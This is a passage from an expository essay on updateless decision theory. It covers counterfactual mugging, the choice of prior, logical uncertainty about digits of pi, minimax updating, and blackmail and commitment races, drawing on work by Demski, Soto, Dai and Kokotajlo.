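The result in the first row goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein. In the three rows marked "Yes", a policy is ratifiable exactly when the rate of change of ex ante expected utility is zero or negative as probability begins to shift towards any act. The best policy passes this test because no shift improves on it, but other policies may pass too.

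An example from the paper shows how bad these can be. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Theodora must choose twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora chooses, she cooperates with probability

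```
F(p)  =  1/6 + 2p² - (4/3)p³
```

Theodora would behave in just this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, took the act that most of them chose, and followed it with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea. As a thirder, Dorothea believes with probability 6/7 that she is one of the simulations. Three policies are then ratifiable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante expected utility |
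|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is her best policy, and the second is the worst. At 0.36 she is indifferent between her two acts, so causal reasoning gives her no reason to move, although a small step in either direction would help. CDT therefore permits the ex ante optimum in this example but does not select it. Dorothea would have to compare the three policies by their ex ante value to pick the best one, as a follower of UDT does from the start.

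### Where the repair fails

The theorems also assume that, once the policies are fixed, each dependant randomises independently every time it acts. Cooper and colleagues show that the theorems need this assumption. The theorems also define the ex ante optimum evidentially, by conditioning on the agent's policy, so they do not justify a causal agent's plan to take both boxes when the forecast depends only on facts fixed at her birth.

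They also need continuity. A predictor's response jumps if, for example, it fills the box for agents who are certain to take one box but leaves it empty for anyone with even a tiny chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a decision problem with jumps whose only ex ante optimal policy is not ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements. First, if an exact copy of the agent might exist, she must give some probability to being that copy and expect it to do what she does. Second, she must give no probability to being in a situation that can't arise under her policy.

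A philosophical difficulty also arises when an agent knows that a predictor has run no simulation and has only studied a file about her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway, because what she can identify with depends only on how a thing behaves. This suggestion also has to cover cases where she and the dependant see different things. They note that if twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, a CDT agent who sees her own shoes and rules out being the other twin may no longer find the ex ante optimum ratifiable. To keep it ratifiable, she must give some probability to being someone whose shoes are not the colour she sees. Such beliefs look more like a device for getting the right policy out of CDT than a description of her situation.

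### When the worst case changes with the data

The driver's trouble comes from forgetting. An agent with perfect memory can also depart from her best plan if she has a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior. Under *minimax*, a common rule for such an agent, she chooses the option whose worst-case expected loss over the set is smallest.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example that can be retold in medical terms. A doctor knows that two thirds of her patients have a certain illness. A test strip turns red or blue for each patient, but she has no idea how the colour is related to the illness. She loses 1 for each wrong diagnosis.

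In advance, her best rule is to ignore the strip and diagnose the illness every time. She will be wrong about the third of patients who are healthy, so her expected loss is 1/3. Now suppose she sees a red strip and updates every distribution in her set. In some of them everyone with a red strip is ill, and in others nobody is. The probability of illness was exactly 2/3, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. Each diagnosis is certain to be wrong under some distribution in her set, so she protects herself by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected loss of 1/2. A blue strip has the same effect. Before the test, she already knows that she will toss the coin and that this is worse on average than her original rule under every distribution in her set.

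The rules differ because the worst case changes. Once the doctor sees a strip's colour, she worries that nobody with a strip of that colour is ill. This can't be true of both colours, since two thirds of her patients are ill. When she evaluates a rule in advance, a single distribution has to cover both colours. If nobody with a red strip is ill, then at most a third of the strips can be red, and at least two thirds of the patients with a blue strip must be ill.

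Grünwald and Halpern describe this as two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution before the observation, and the plan made in advance is optimal. In the second, he picks after seeing the observation, and updating each distribution is optimal. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game she is playing. Most agents face no bookie, however, and the distribution of illness among the doctor's patients does not change once she has seen the strip. The first game is therefore the better model of her case, but if she updates each distribution, she acts as if she were playing the second.

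They also identify a sufficient, but not necessary, condition for the two rules to agree. A set of distributions is *rectangular* if combining any of its probabilities for the observations with any of its conditional distributions for each observation always gives a distribution in the set. If the set is rectangular and there are finitely many observations, outcomes and acts, every rule that is minimax after the data is also minimax in advance. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives each observation a nonzero probability.

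Meeting this condition can require an agent to discard knowledge. The doctor would become consistent but lose the one thing she knew. To make her set rectangular, she would have to add distributions in which nobody is ill, whatever the colour of the strip.

### Statistical rules that are hard to follow through

Many statisticians choose a decision rule before seeing any data, judging rules by their worst-case performance. Lim and Park examine whether someone who has seen the data would still want to follow such a rule. One popular criterion is *minimax regret*, which picks the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the best that anyone who knew the truth could achieve.

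These criteria involve no prior, so there is nothing obvious to update. Lim and Park solve this by looking for the *least favourable prior*, the one an adversary would choose to make the decision as hard as possible. They prove that, after almost any data this prior allows, an agent following a minimax rule chooses the same act as an ordinary Bayesian who has updated it. Anyone considering the rule can then check whether the updated beliefs are reasonable.

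In one example, researchers toss a fair coin to assign each of 1,100 patients to one of two treatments. The old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule in effect gives each treatment a point for each of its own successes and each of the other's failures. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 points and the old one 550 + 1 = 551, so the rule selects the treatment that worked 55% of the time over the one that worked 99% of the time. Every least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, and no data can change that. The observed difference is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.

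A defender of the rule could reply that a fair coin would practically never split the patients 1,000 to 100, so behaving badly in that case loses almost nothing on average. But Lim and Park also find milder cases in data from a 2020 experiment, in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told some Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 others. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, yet the minimax-regret rule recommends withholding the information. The same conflict appears in 17 other subgroups, mostly at the weaker 10% level. The subgroups overlap and many are small, so they show that such conflicts occur in practice but are poor evidence of how often.

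Lim and Park then describe two classes of criteria that avoid the problem, one for loss and one for regret. The decision maker needs a probability μ(z) for each possible set of data z, and a set Q(z) of beliefs that she expects to use if she sees z. For the first class, she picks the rule δ that maximises

```
sum over all z of   μ(z) × [ lowest expected utility of δ(z)
                             under any belief in Q(z) ]
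```

The second class replaces the lowest expected utility with the highest expected regret, and minimises the sum. Criteria in both classes take the worst case separately for each z, so each act appears only in its own term, as in the proof that ordinary evidence causes no trouble, and the best rule in advance is also best afterwards. Lim and Park prove that a person's choices meet a short list of conditions exactly when she uses a criterion of the first class, and they prove a similar result for the second. The central condition is that when two rules differ only in what they prescribe for z, her choice between them does not depend on what they prescribe for other data.

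Q(z) need not come from updating a prior. It could be a confidence interval, and in the treatment problem a symmetric interval around the estimated effect leads the decision maker to choose whichever treatment had the higher success rate. Consistency is therefore little evidence that the beliefs are good. The doctor is consistent whether she expects to use every possible probability of illness after seeing the strip or to keep using 2/3 whatever its colour. In the first case she tosses a coin and has an expected loss of 1/2, and in the second her expected loss is 1/3. Like any sophisticated chooser, Lim and Park's decision maker avoids a conflict with her later self, but her result may be worse.

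### Updating and the $100

Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega makes its forecast by simulating the agent as she would be on seeing tails. Then seeing tails doesn't tell her that the coin landed tails, because the simulation sees tails even when the coin landed heads. A thirder gives a probability of one half to being the simulation and one half to being real. If she is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real person $10,000, and if she is real, paying costs her $100. A CDT agent who updates in this way and cares about what the real person receives therefore expects to gain $4,950 by paying, the same value that UDT assigns to the policy of paying.

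She has updated on everything she has seen and still pays. An updating agent usually refuses because of a further assumption that her evidence rules out heads. This assumption comes from the puzzle's instruction to ignore the chance that she is a simulation. Under that instruction, no rule for dividing belief among positions helps, because every position she still considers possible is in the branch where Omega only takes her money. She can then get the ex ante optimum only by ranking policies under a prior that still gives heads some weight.

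## Which earlier standpoint? Bad priors and facts of logic

UDT's recommendations depend on the quality of the agent's prior, so an agent with a foolish prior would keep acting foolishly however much evidence she saw. UDT therefore needs an account of which earlier beliefs an agent should use. This is harder to give when she is uncertain about a mathematical question, because only one answer was ever possible.

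### Adopting the theory late

On 5 March a woman sees a stranger's coin land tails. She reads about UDT on 10 March and adopts it. On 12 March she sees the stranger toss a second coin, which also lands tails. On 15 March Omega appears, explains that both tosses were counterfactual muggings on the usual terms, and asks her to pay $100 for each.

| Beliefs she uses to rank policies | Coin of 5 March | Coin of 12 March |
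|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs on 10 March, when she adopted UDT | Refuse | Pay |
| The beliefs she ought to have with no evidence | Pay | Pay |
| The first beliefs she ever had | Depends on what she believed as an infant | Depends on what she believed as an infant |

Few people would defend an infant's beliefs as a guide to action, and Meacham's ur-priors, in the second row, are meant to avoid them. The choice between the other two is harder. A common argument for UDT is that an agent who could rewrite herself would choose to follow it. On 10 March, this argument supports only the top row, because she already knows how the first coin landed and, as she sees it, a rule that makes her pay for it just costs her $100.

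But in the top row, her behaviour depends on when she adopted UDT. A friend with the same evidence and goals who had adopted it in February would pay for both coins. Using evidence-free beliefs avoids this, but someone has to work out what those beliefs are, and they may give weight to some very strange possibilities.

### Lizards in the prior

In stories about Omega, the prior comes from the story. When we read that a fair coin landed tails, we assume the agent gave heads and tails equal probability before the toss. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that a real agent has to learn what kind of situation she is in. To learn this, she needs a broad prior. A standard example is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world that a computer could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs.

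Demski imagines that such a prior includes Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would. Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward, and suppose that otherwise the agent is on Earth and meets Omega. Paying Omega is worth (1 − ε) × $4,950 and refusing is worth ε × R. She therefore refuses whenever R is above $4,950 if ε is one half, or above about $4.95 billion if ε is one in a million. This holds even if she has seen nothing but Earth all her life, because she ranks policies under a prior that never changes.

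An agent who updates would also refuse Omega, but the lizards might just as well reward people for burning their savings. The updating agent would ignore the lizards once she was sure she was on Earth, while the updateless agent might burn her savings.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that updating agents have similar problems. For example, someone might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and nothing she sees in life will refute this. Demski replied that UDT has this problem and also the problem of the lizards, which evidence can refute. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding an act might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel. The cancellation would have to be very exact, because if the reward and the punishment are both a trillion dollars,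 a difference in probability of one in a hundred million is worth $10,000, more than the mugging itself. Limiting how much any outcome can be worth would help, because it would cap R.

### The same coin every week

Demski's essay opens with a simpler case. Omega asks for $100 because its coin landed tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same toss, and explains that it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that she would pay on tails.

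Her prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so each payment has the same ex ante value as the first, $4,950. Without discounting, a policy of paying for n weeks and then stopping is worth $4,950 × n, so she never reaches a week in which stopping looks better. After 100 weeks she has paid $10,000, and after fifty years $260,000. She knows throughout that the coin landed tails and that she will never receive anything in return.

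Some commenters were untroubled by this, arguing that a 50% chance of gaining $26 million far outweighs a 50% chance of losing $260,000, so the repeated bet is good if the single one is. Another compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Both comments are fair because repetition doesn't change the odds, though it does make the losses from never updating easier to feel. Demski later accepted that the example appeals mainly to people who already share his intuition, and said that Lizard World made the point better.

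### Letting the prior catch up

Demski wants an agent that remains updateless for a while but eventually faces the facts. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general idea as allowing some changes in the agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski formulates one version, which he calls *Eventual Learning*. Let P(t) be the beliefs the agent would have in week t if she had updated on everything. Then

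```
in week t, she follows UDT with the prior P(f(t)),
where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit
```

Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and she understands the game from the start but learns in week 1 how the coin landed. For the first nine weeks she uses P(0), which still gives heads a probability of one half, so she pays $900 in total. From week 10 she uses P(1) or later beliefs, which rule out heads, and she stops. But if Omega tosses a new coin every week, the prior she uses never includes the result of the current toss, so she goes on paying. Demski wants this behaviour, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He also leaves open whether some broad prior would lead an ordinary follower of UDT to behave this way without changing her prior.

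Demski defends revising the prior by distinguishing a reason that counts under the prior from a good reason. Suppose we were building a machine that follows UDT, and we knew exactly what it should value. We would want to give it our own prior, but we might be unable to tell which of two candidates was ours. If the machine could find out, and the wrong prior would lead to catastrophe, we would want it to learn which was right and then use that one. He thinks people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

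The most direct objection, which he attributes to an imaginary opponent, is that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, because in week 1 she would like to bind herself to keep paying after week 10. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT itself is free of such wishes. The next year he helped to supply a proof in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025). The paper defines a set of properties as *tiling* if an agent that has them has no wish to change them in her later selves. It assumes that the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, another policy behaves identically without the rewriting and is therefore worth the same. An agent who ranks whole policies therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite herself.

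Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent chooses everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self to think. Their theorem for the 2009 version of UDT, which chooses one act at a time, needs a further assumption. If another policy is at least as good as the agent's overall, she must judge each of its acts, on its own, to be at least as good as hers. They call this "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker assumptions.

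The theorems answer part of Demski's earlier reply, but they don't help to choose a prior. They use the same prior throughout, and a follower of the lizards' wishes would satisfy them too. One commenter also doubted that the assumptions hold in practice. A person's decision today mostly resembles other people's decisions, whereas the decision of a vastly more intelligent successor a thousand years later might mostly resemble those of other such minds. If so, the earlier agent might not want the later one to act on those resemblances. Demski agreed that ruling this out requires a big assumption.

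### When an updateless agent learns anyway

Another objection to Demski is that ordinary UDT already learns. A commenter imagined two envelopes, one that holds $100 and one that costs $10,000 to open. A long computation would reveal which one holds the $100. Opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average, abstaining is worth 0, and doing the computation first is worth $100. An updateless agent with enough time therefore does the computation and opens the envelope with the $100, just as the car buyer acts on the mechanic's verdict.

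Demski answers that this works only if what happens in one possible world doesn't matter in another. His *Geometric UDT* (2025) illustrates the point with an AI whose designers have narrowed human values down to rainbows or puppies and give each possibility a probability of one half. The AI will soon be able to find out which is right. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table gives the expected utility of three policies under the prior.

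| Policy | People care only about the world they are in | People also care about the other possible world |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out what people value and make that | 95 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, people who value rainbows also want rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and people who value puppies also want puppies in the world where people value rainbows. Demski calls values like these "nosy neighbors". With these values, an updateless AI always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies.

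He proposes treating the two hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. The fallback is what an updating agent would do. The AI then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. In the right-hand column, the fallback is worth 100 if rainbows are the true value and 90 if puppies are. No policy improves on both figures, so the AI makes whatever people turn out to value. An ordinary updateless agent could also make this choice if her prior were 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies, because all three policies then tie. Demski calls such a prior "fair", in contrast to the agent's "honest" prior.

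A commenter replied that if both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, always making rainbows is the right answer. Demski accepts this if the even odds describe what people want, but not if people have true values and don't yet know which they are. He says the bargain is better by those true values, whatever they are. That is correct compared with an updating agent, since no hypothesis ends up worse off, but not compared with UDT. The bargain protects each hypothesis from being ignored, but if rainbows are the true value, it is worth only 100, while always making rainbows is worth 200.

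The rule also has technical faults. Read literally, it rewards policies that leave every hypothesis worse off. Making nothing, for example, changes the two values by −100 and −90, whose product is 9,000. Excluding policies that leave any hypothesis worse off would fix this. Demski admits a more serious difficulty. Two exactly opposed hypotheses can never both gain, so the product can't guide the agent towards improvements for the others.

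In counterfactual mugging, if the agent treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, the rule's fallback is to refuse. Paying gains $10,000 on heads but loses $100 on tails, so she refuses. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes of the toss, she can gain by paying. Her answer therefore depends on how she divides up her prior, which reopens the question the bargain was supposed to settle.

The earlier essay describes a bargain in which the agent does sometimes pay. She starts with $500, and Omega will visit her five times about the same coin.

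| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 25,250 | 0 |

Paying five times gives the highest average, and paying twice gives the highest product. But the product column is based on the assumption that both branches would have nothing if the negotiation failed. If they would keep their $500 instead, any payment leaves the tails branch worse off, and the best bargain is never to pay. Demski recognises that the tails branch has no reason to negotiate over a mugging alone, and imagines the payments as part of a larger deal.

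### From coins to digits of pi

Omega can also base its offer on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays her $10,000, provided she would have handed over the $100 on learning that it was even. Before anyone calculates the digit, she gives each parity a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. After the calculation, she knows that the digit is even and could never have been odd, whereas the coin could have landed heads.

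*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and will receive whatever the successor earns. Deciding whether the successor should pay is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits it hasn't calculated should accept, so it should write a successor that pays. If it would refuse to pay in the successor's place, it has a reason to rewrite itself.

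The argument works for an agent who starts out ignorant of the digit, but it doesn't specify which ignorant standpoint she should use. Pi begins 3.14, so its second decimal digit is even. If Omega made the offer about that digit, hardly anyone would pay, although a child who had never heard of pi would have assigned a probability of one half to both even and odd. If the woman who adopted UDT on 10 March uses her beliefs from that day, she refuses to pay for the second digit but pays for one that she calculates in April. If she uses beliefs that include no mathematics, she has to pay for both.

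It is also unclear what Omega is supposed to predict. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent who verifies the digit before deciding. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what she would have done after verifying that it was even, but a correct check would have shown that it was odd. If the agent doesn't check, Omega could find the answer by simulating her and telling the simulation that the digit is even. If she does check, Omega has to suppose that she miscalculated, and she may not care what she would do in that case.

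### What a limited agent may work out

In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1, so an ideal agent is never unsure about a digit of pi. Any real agent has to act before it has worked everything out, so it needs something like probabilities for claims it has neither proved nor disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one answer, logical induction. Every day, a logical inductor assigns each arithmetical sentence a price, as if the sentence were a stock, and this price serves as its probability. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. For a digit of pi too distant to calculate, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1.

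These prices change as theorems arrive, so a logical inductor updates. To use one for UDT, an agent could run it for a fixed time, choose the policy that looks best under the final prices, and follow that policy from then on. Two games show why the stopping time matters. In one, she wins $100 for correctly naming the parity of a digit. Her best policy is to calculate the digit and name its parity, which is worth $100, whereas guessing is worth $50. In the other, Omega offers the mugging on the same digit, and her best policy is to pay if it is even. She needs to stop late enough to understand both games but before she has calculated the digit. If she stops very early, her prices are poor and she may choose a poor policy. If she stops after she has calculated that the digit is even, she refuses to pay Omega.

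She can't avoid the problem by ignoring all logical facts. To rank policies, she has to work out that half of 10,000 minus half of 100 is 4,950, which is itself a logical fact. She must let some calculations guide her and exclude others, and nobody has found a generally accepted rule for deciding which.

Several people have tried to build a prior over mathematics directly. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt that scores every complete theory, consistent or not, by the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement then takes the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. This approach had trouble with the same forecast, what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that rested on a confusion between two kinds of knowledge an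 agent might set aside: which logical theory describes its world, and what particular computations return. Only setting aside the second would make the agent updateless about digits.

*UDT1.01* looks for a workable approximation. It separates plannable observations, for which an agent could decide her response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which she couldn't or didn't. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, an agent who considers how her act matters in other branches uses the beliefs of the most recent version of herself that meets a certain condition, so the standpoint moves with time instead of staying fixed at the start.

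A simpler proposal is for the agent to be updateless about observations but to update on everything she works out. A review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* recommends much the same division, with a fixed prior for physics and learning for logic. The agent would pay when the outcome depends on a coin and refuse when it depends on a digit of pi. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and she wouldn't need to imagine impossible worlds. But she would still write a successor that pays in the pi case, so she isn't fully consistent over time. The line between observing and working things out may also be blurred in places. For example, when she reads the display of a pocket calculator, she learns a fact of arithmetic by observation.

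### Commitment against learning

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, argued in 2024 that the difficulty is fundamental. An agent who lets her actions depend on a digit of pi can use that digit wherever it helps. But if she lets it affect her answer to Omega, she loses the gain from being predictably willing to pay. Soto thinks she faces this trade-off with every piece of information, whether about mathematics or the world.

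If she could foresee every use of the digit, she could have both benefits. For example, she could commit to calculating it only if a quiz show host asks for it, and to forgetting it afterwards. But she can't foresee everything a fact will be good for. Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding what to use wouldn't solve the problem. If her later decision depends on what she has learned, a predictor can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, she is still deciding from her prior.

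Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. On his account, learning is responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted. An updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because information doesn't stop her from coordinating with her earlier self or with the selves she might have been. Soto agreed and said he had exaggerated when he described such agents as afraid of information. He said the problem is that the agent uses her prior to decide which information should affect which acts, and different priors lead to different decisions.

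Yudkowsky is right that UDT gives up nothing when judged by the agent's own prior. Soto is concerned with bad priors. If an updateless agent's prior wrongly implies that some fact should not affect its acts, the agent won't correct the mistake when it discovers it, unless its policy already allowed for the discovery. Bad priors can ruin updating agents too. Someone who becomes less confident in the next sunrise each time the sun rises will only make worse predictions with experience. But an updating agent can often recover from a merely careless prior, and an updateless agent may not.

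Soto also formalized the choices between the extremes. He says that an agent updates on a piece of information if she would have acted differently had the information been different. An updateless commitment is then a set of pieces of information that she commits not to update on. With three pieces, she has eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. One commitment is more updateless than another if it covers everything the other covers and something more. Many pairs of commitments can't be ranked this way, such as ignoring only the first piece and ignoring only the second.

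A real agent could learn infinitely many things, so she can't list them. She has to commit to a program that sorts information as it arrives, and she may not know what the program will do with a given item. Trying to find out can reveal the information she wanted to set aside. Soto concluded that more formal work of this sort would do little to help people decide which commitments to make, and that they should look at particular kinds of information and judge which are safe to learn.

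A commenter on Demski's essay took a similar view of his attempt to revise the prior, arguing that no general test separates safe updates from unsafe ones. For any update, including one about which prior the agent endorses, there might be a predictor that punishes it. Demski answered that when muggings repeat, an agent can pay on some occasions and refuse on others, keeping part of the gain without losing too much in any branch. The commenter replied that the agent still has to either pay or refuse each time. Both are right, and an agent who meets Omega only once can't alternate between paying and refusing.

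### Dai's unsolved problems

Dai, who invented UDT, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he didn't know whether it was on the right track. He thought UDT had turned one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT, into many, and he listed seven.

- UDT assumes that agents don't care especially about themselves, here and now, but people seem to.
- Races to commit first can extend to the order in which agents work things out, and nobody knows how to make the obvious form of logical updatelessness work.
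- UDT treats different rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world, such as halfing and thirding, as different preferences. Dai asks whether this is right and where such preferences would come from.
- A few followers of CDT can do better than a large population of UDT agents in anonymous prisoner's dilemmas.
- Game theory becomes more confusing for UDT agents than it ever was for followers of CDT.
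- UDT assumes that an agent can read her own source code and inputs, which would let her work out how her choices relate to those of other agents. Human beings can't do this.
- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "if my algorithm returned this", or a proof that any definition leads to sensible choices.

The payoffs from the twin case illustrate the problem about CDT agents. Suppose 99% of the population follows UDT and 1% follows CDT, and partners meet once without knowing each other's type. UDT agents cooperate, because most of them will meet someone who reasons as they do, and they average $990,000. CDT agents defect and average $991,000. Each UDT agent does far better than if all of them defected, but if agents imitate those who earn more, defection will spread.

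Dai added that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven, and that he had mostly stopped working on them to study how philosophy makes progress.

### What would count as a solution

A solution to the problem of the standpoint would have to give a prior, or a rule for revising one, that an agent with limited computing power could use. It would also have to include a proof that she learns what kind of world she is in, pays Omega when it tosses a new coin each time, and calculates a digit when someone will reward her for naming it. The proof would also have to show that she doesn't spend her life obeying lizards and has no reason to replace her own decision rule.

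The proof would apply only to a specified set of worlds, since a predictor could conceivably punish any rule. Demski compares this with learning theory, where researchers often assume that the environment contains no traps, meaning mistakes from which an agent can never recover. For UDT, the corresponding assumption would limit how much one branch can depend on what the agent does in others. But his imaginary opponent says that someone would then have to explain why this limit holds in the real world.

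*Understanding Trust* supplies part of such a proof for agents whose prior stays fixed. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken one of its assumptions so that the agent no longer needs to know every logical truth. The assumption may fail at first, provided the average failure shrinks to zero as she learns. Even if that proof is sound, it concerns only whether she would keep her decision rule. Solving the problem of the standpoint also requires a result about which prior she should start from. Any such result must meet or relax a condition stated in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

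## Can the agent be exploited? Threats, commitment races and new possibilities

An agent's prior also determines how she treats people who want something from her. If they can predict what she will do, they may threaten her, commit themselves before she does, or raise a possibility she has never considered. Unlike the victims of money pumps, the agents in this section have orderly preferences, but others can exploit how they respond to what they learn.

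### Blackmail

A blackmailer demands something that would make his victim worse off by 5 and threatens to make her worse off by 10 if she refuses. Suppose a share c of blackmailers threaten everyone and always carry out the threat if the victim refuses. The others correctly predict each victim's policy and threaten only those who would give in.

| Victim's policy | Loss to blackmailers who forecast (1 − c) | Loss to blackmailers who threaten everyone (c) | Average loss |
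|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 10c |

Refusing is the better policy when c, the share of blackmailers who threaten everyone, is below 1/2. If c is 1/10, an agent that refuses loses 1 on average, while one that pays loses 5.

A follower of CDT pays because, by the time the threat reaches her, the blackmailer has already made his forecast, and she can only choose between losing 5 and losing 10. Every blackmailer can foresee this, so she loses 5 every time. She would do better to bind herself to refuse before anyone makes a forecast. With c at 0.1, that commitment would be worth 4 to her.

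A resolute agent who decides in advance to refuse, and who always keeps her plans, loses only 10c on average. But the best-known defences of resolute choice don't justify her refusal once a threat has arrived. Her plan fails McClennen's standard because she loses 10 by refusing the threat, while a sophisticated agent in her place would have lost 5. It also fails Gauthier's revised test, because she would have lost only 5 if she had never been disposed to refuse. A blackmailer who knows that she applies either test can threaten her safely. And if she had never thought about blackmail before the threat came, she has no plan to keep.

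An updateless agent compares 5 with 10c under her prior and refuses if c is below 1/2. Suppose c is 0.1 and someone threatens her anyway. She can infer that he is one of the 10% who threaten everyone, because the rest would have left her alone. She still refuses, knowing that she will lose 10 and would have lost only 5 by paying. Schwarz's objection to refusing a demand for $1 applies here too, though with these figures refusing is the better policy even without an almost infallible blackmailer.

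It does need fairly good forecasts. If the forecasting blackmailers are right with probability r, the two policies cost

```
pay:      5 × [ c + (1 - c) × r ]
refuse:  10 × [ c + (1 - c) × (1 - r) ]
```

When r is 0.9, refusing is better only if c is below about 0.41. It is never better when r is two thirds or less, because too many blackmailers then threaten her by mistake.

The result also assumes that an unsuccessful threat has some downside for the blackmailer, such as lost time or the risk of arrest. Otherwise, he would have no reason to spare people who refuse. It assumes too that he carries out his threats. If he did so less than half the time, an agent who had already been threatened would lose less than 5 on average by refusing, so a follower of CDT would refuse as well.

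In this calculation c is fixed, but blackmailers may be able to choose which type to be. If victims pay anyone who has visibly bound himself to carry out his threat, binding himself is profitable and c will rise. An updateless victim might respond with a policy of refusing even those blackmailers, so that nobody gains by becoming one. That works only if blackmailers decide whether to bind themselves by forecasting her policy. If they have bound themselves without considering it, she loses 10 each time.

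### Racing to commit first

When both sides can bind themselves, each wants the other to be the one who responds. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they expect this to invite many more. Each therefore gains by committing before the other, which creates a *commitment race* in which agents may commit before thinking enough.

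The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). The rest of this section uses the following payoffs, with Alice's listed first.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.8, −0.8 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window where Alice can see it, she has to choose between −1 and −10. She swerves, and Bob gets his best result.

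Alice loses because she sees what Bob has done and responds sensibly. If she hadn't been able to see him, or had already thrown out her own wheel, throwing out his would have gained him nothing. She can weaken her position in the same way just by thinking. If she works out that Bob never swerves, she will swerve, and if Bob can predict this, he has a reason to be a driver who never swerves. She may therefore prefer to commit before she thinks about him at all. Kokotajlo stresses that what matters is how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when making its own, not which agent commits first in time.

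If both drivers reason this way, both throw out their steering wheels and crash. They would do better as a pair if each thought for longer, but each has an incentive to commit sooner.

An updateless agent can still do badly in a commitment race. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, and an updateless Alice won't swerve merely because she learns that Bob has dared. Whether she should dare depends on her prior. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that Bob will forecast her policy and yield to it, and a 5% chance that he will dare whatever she does. Always daring is then worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 to her. If her policy is to swerve when dared, Bob will dare in both cases and she will get −1, so she dares. If Bob has the same beliefs about Alice, he dares too, and both get −10.

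Alice and Bob have different priors about who will yield, and each has chosen the policy that is best under their own prior. Seeing the other car keep coming doesn't prevent the crash, because both policies already specify daring in that case. If Bob had assigned a 20% chance to Alice daring no matter what he did, always daring would have been worth −2 to him. He would have adopted a policy of swerving when Alice dared, and they would not have crashed.

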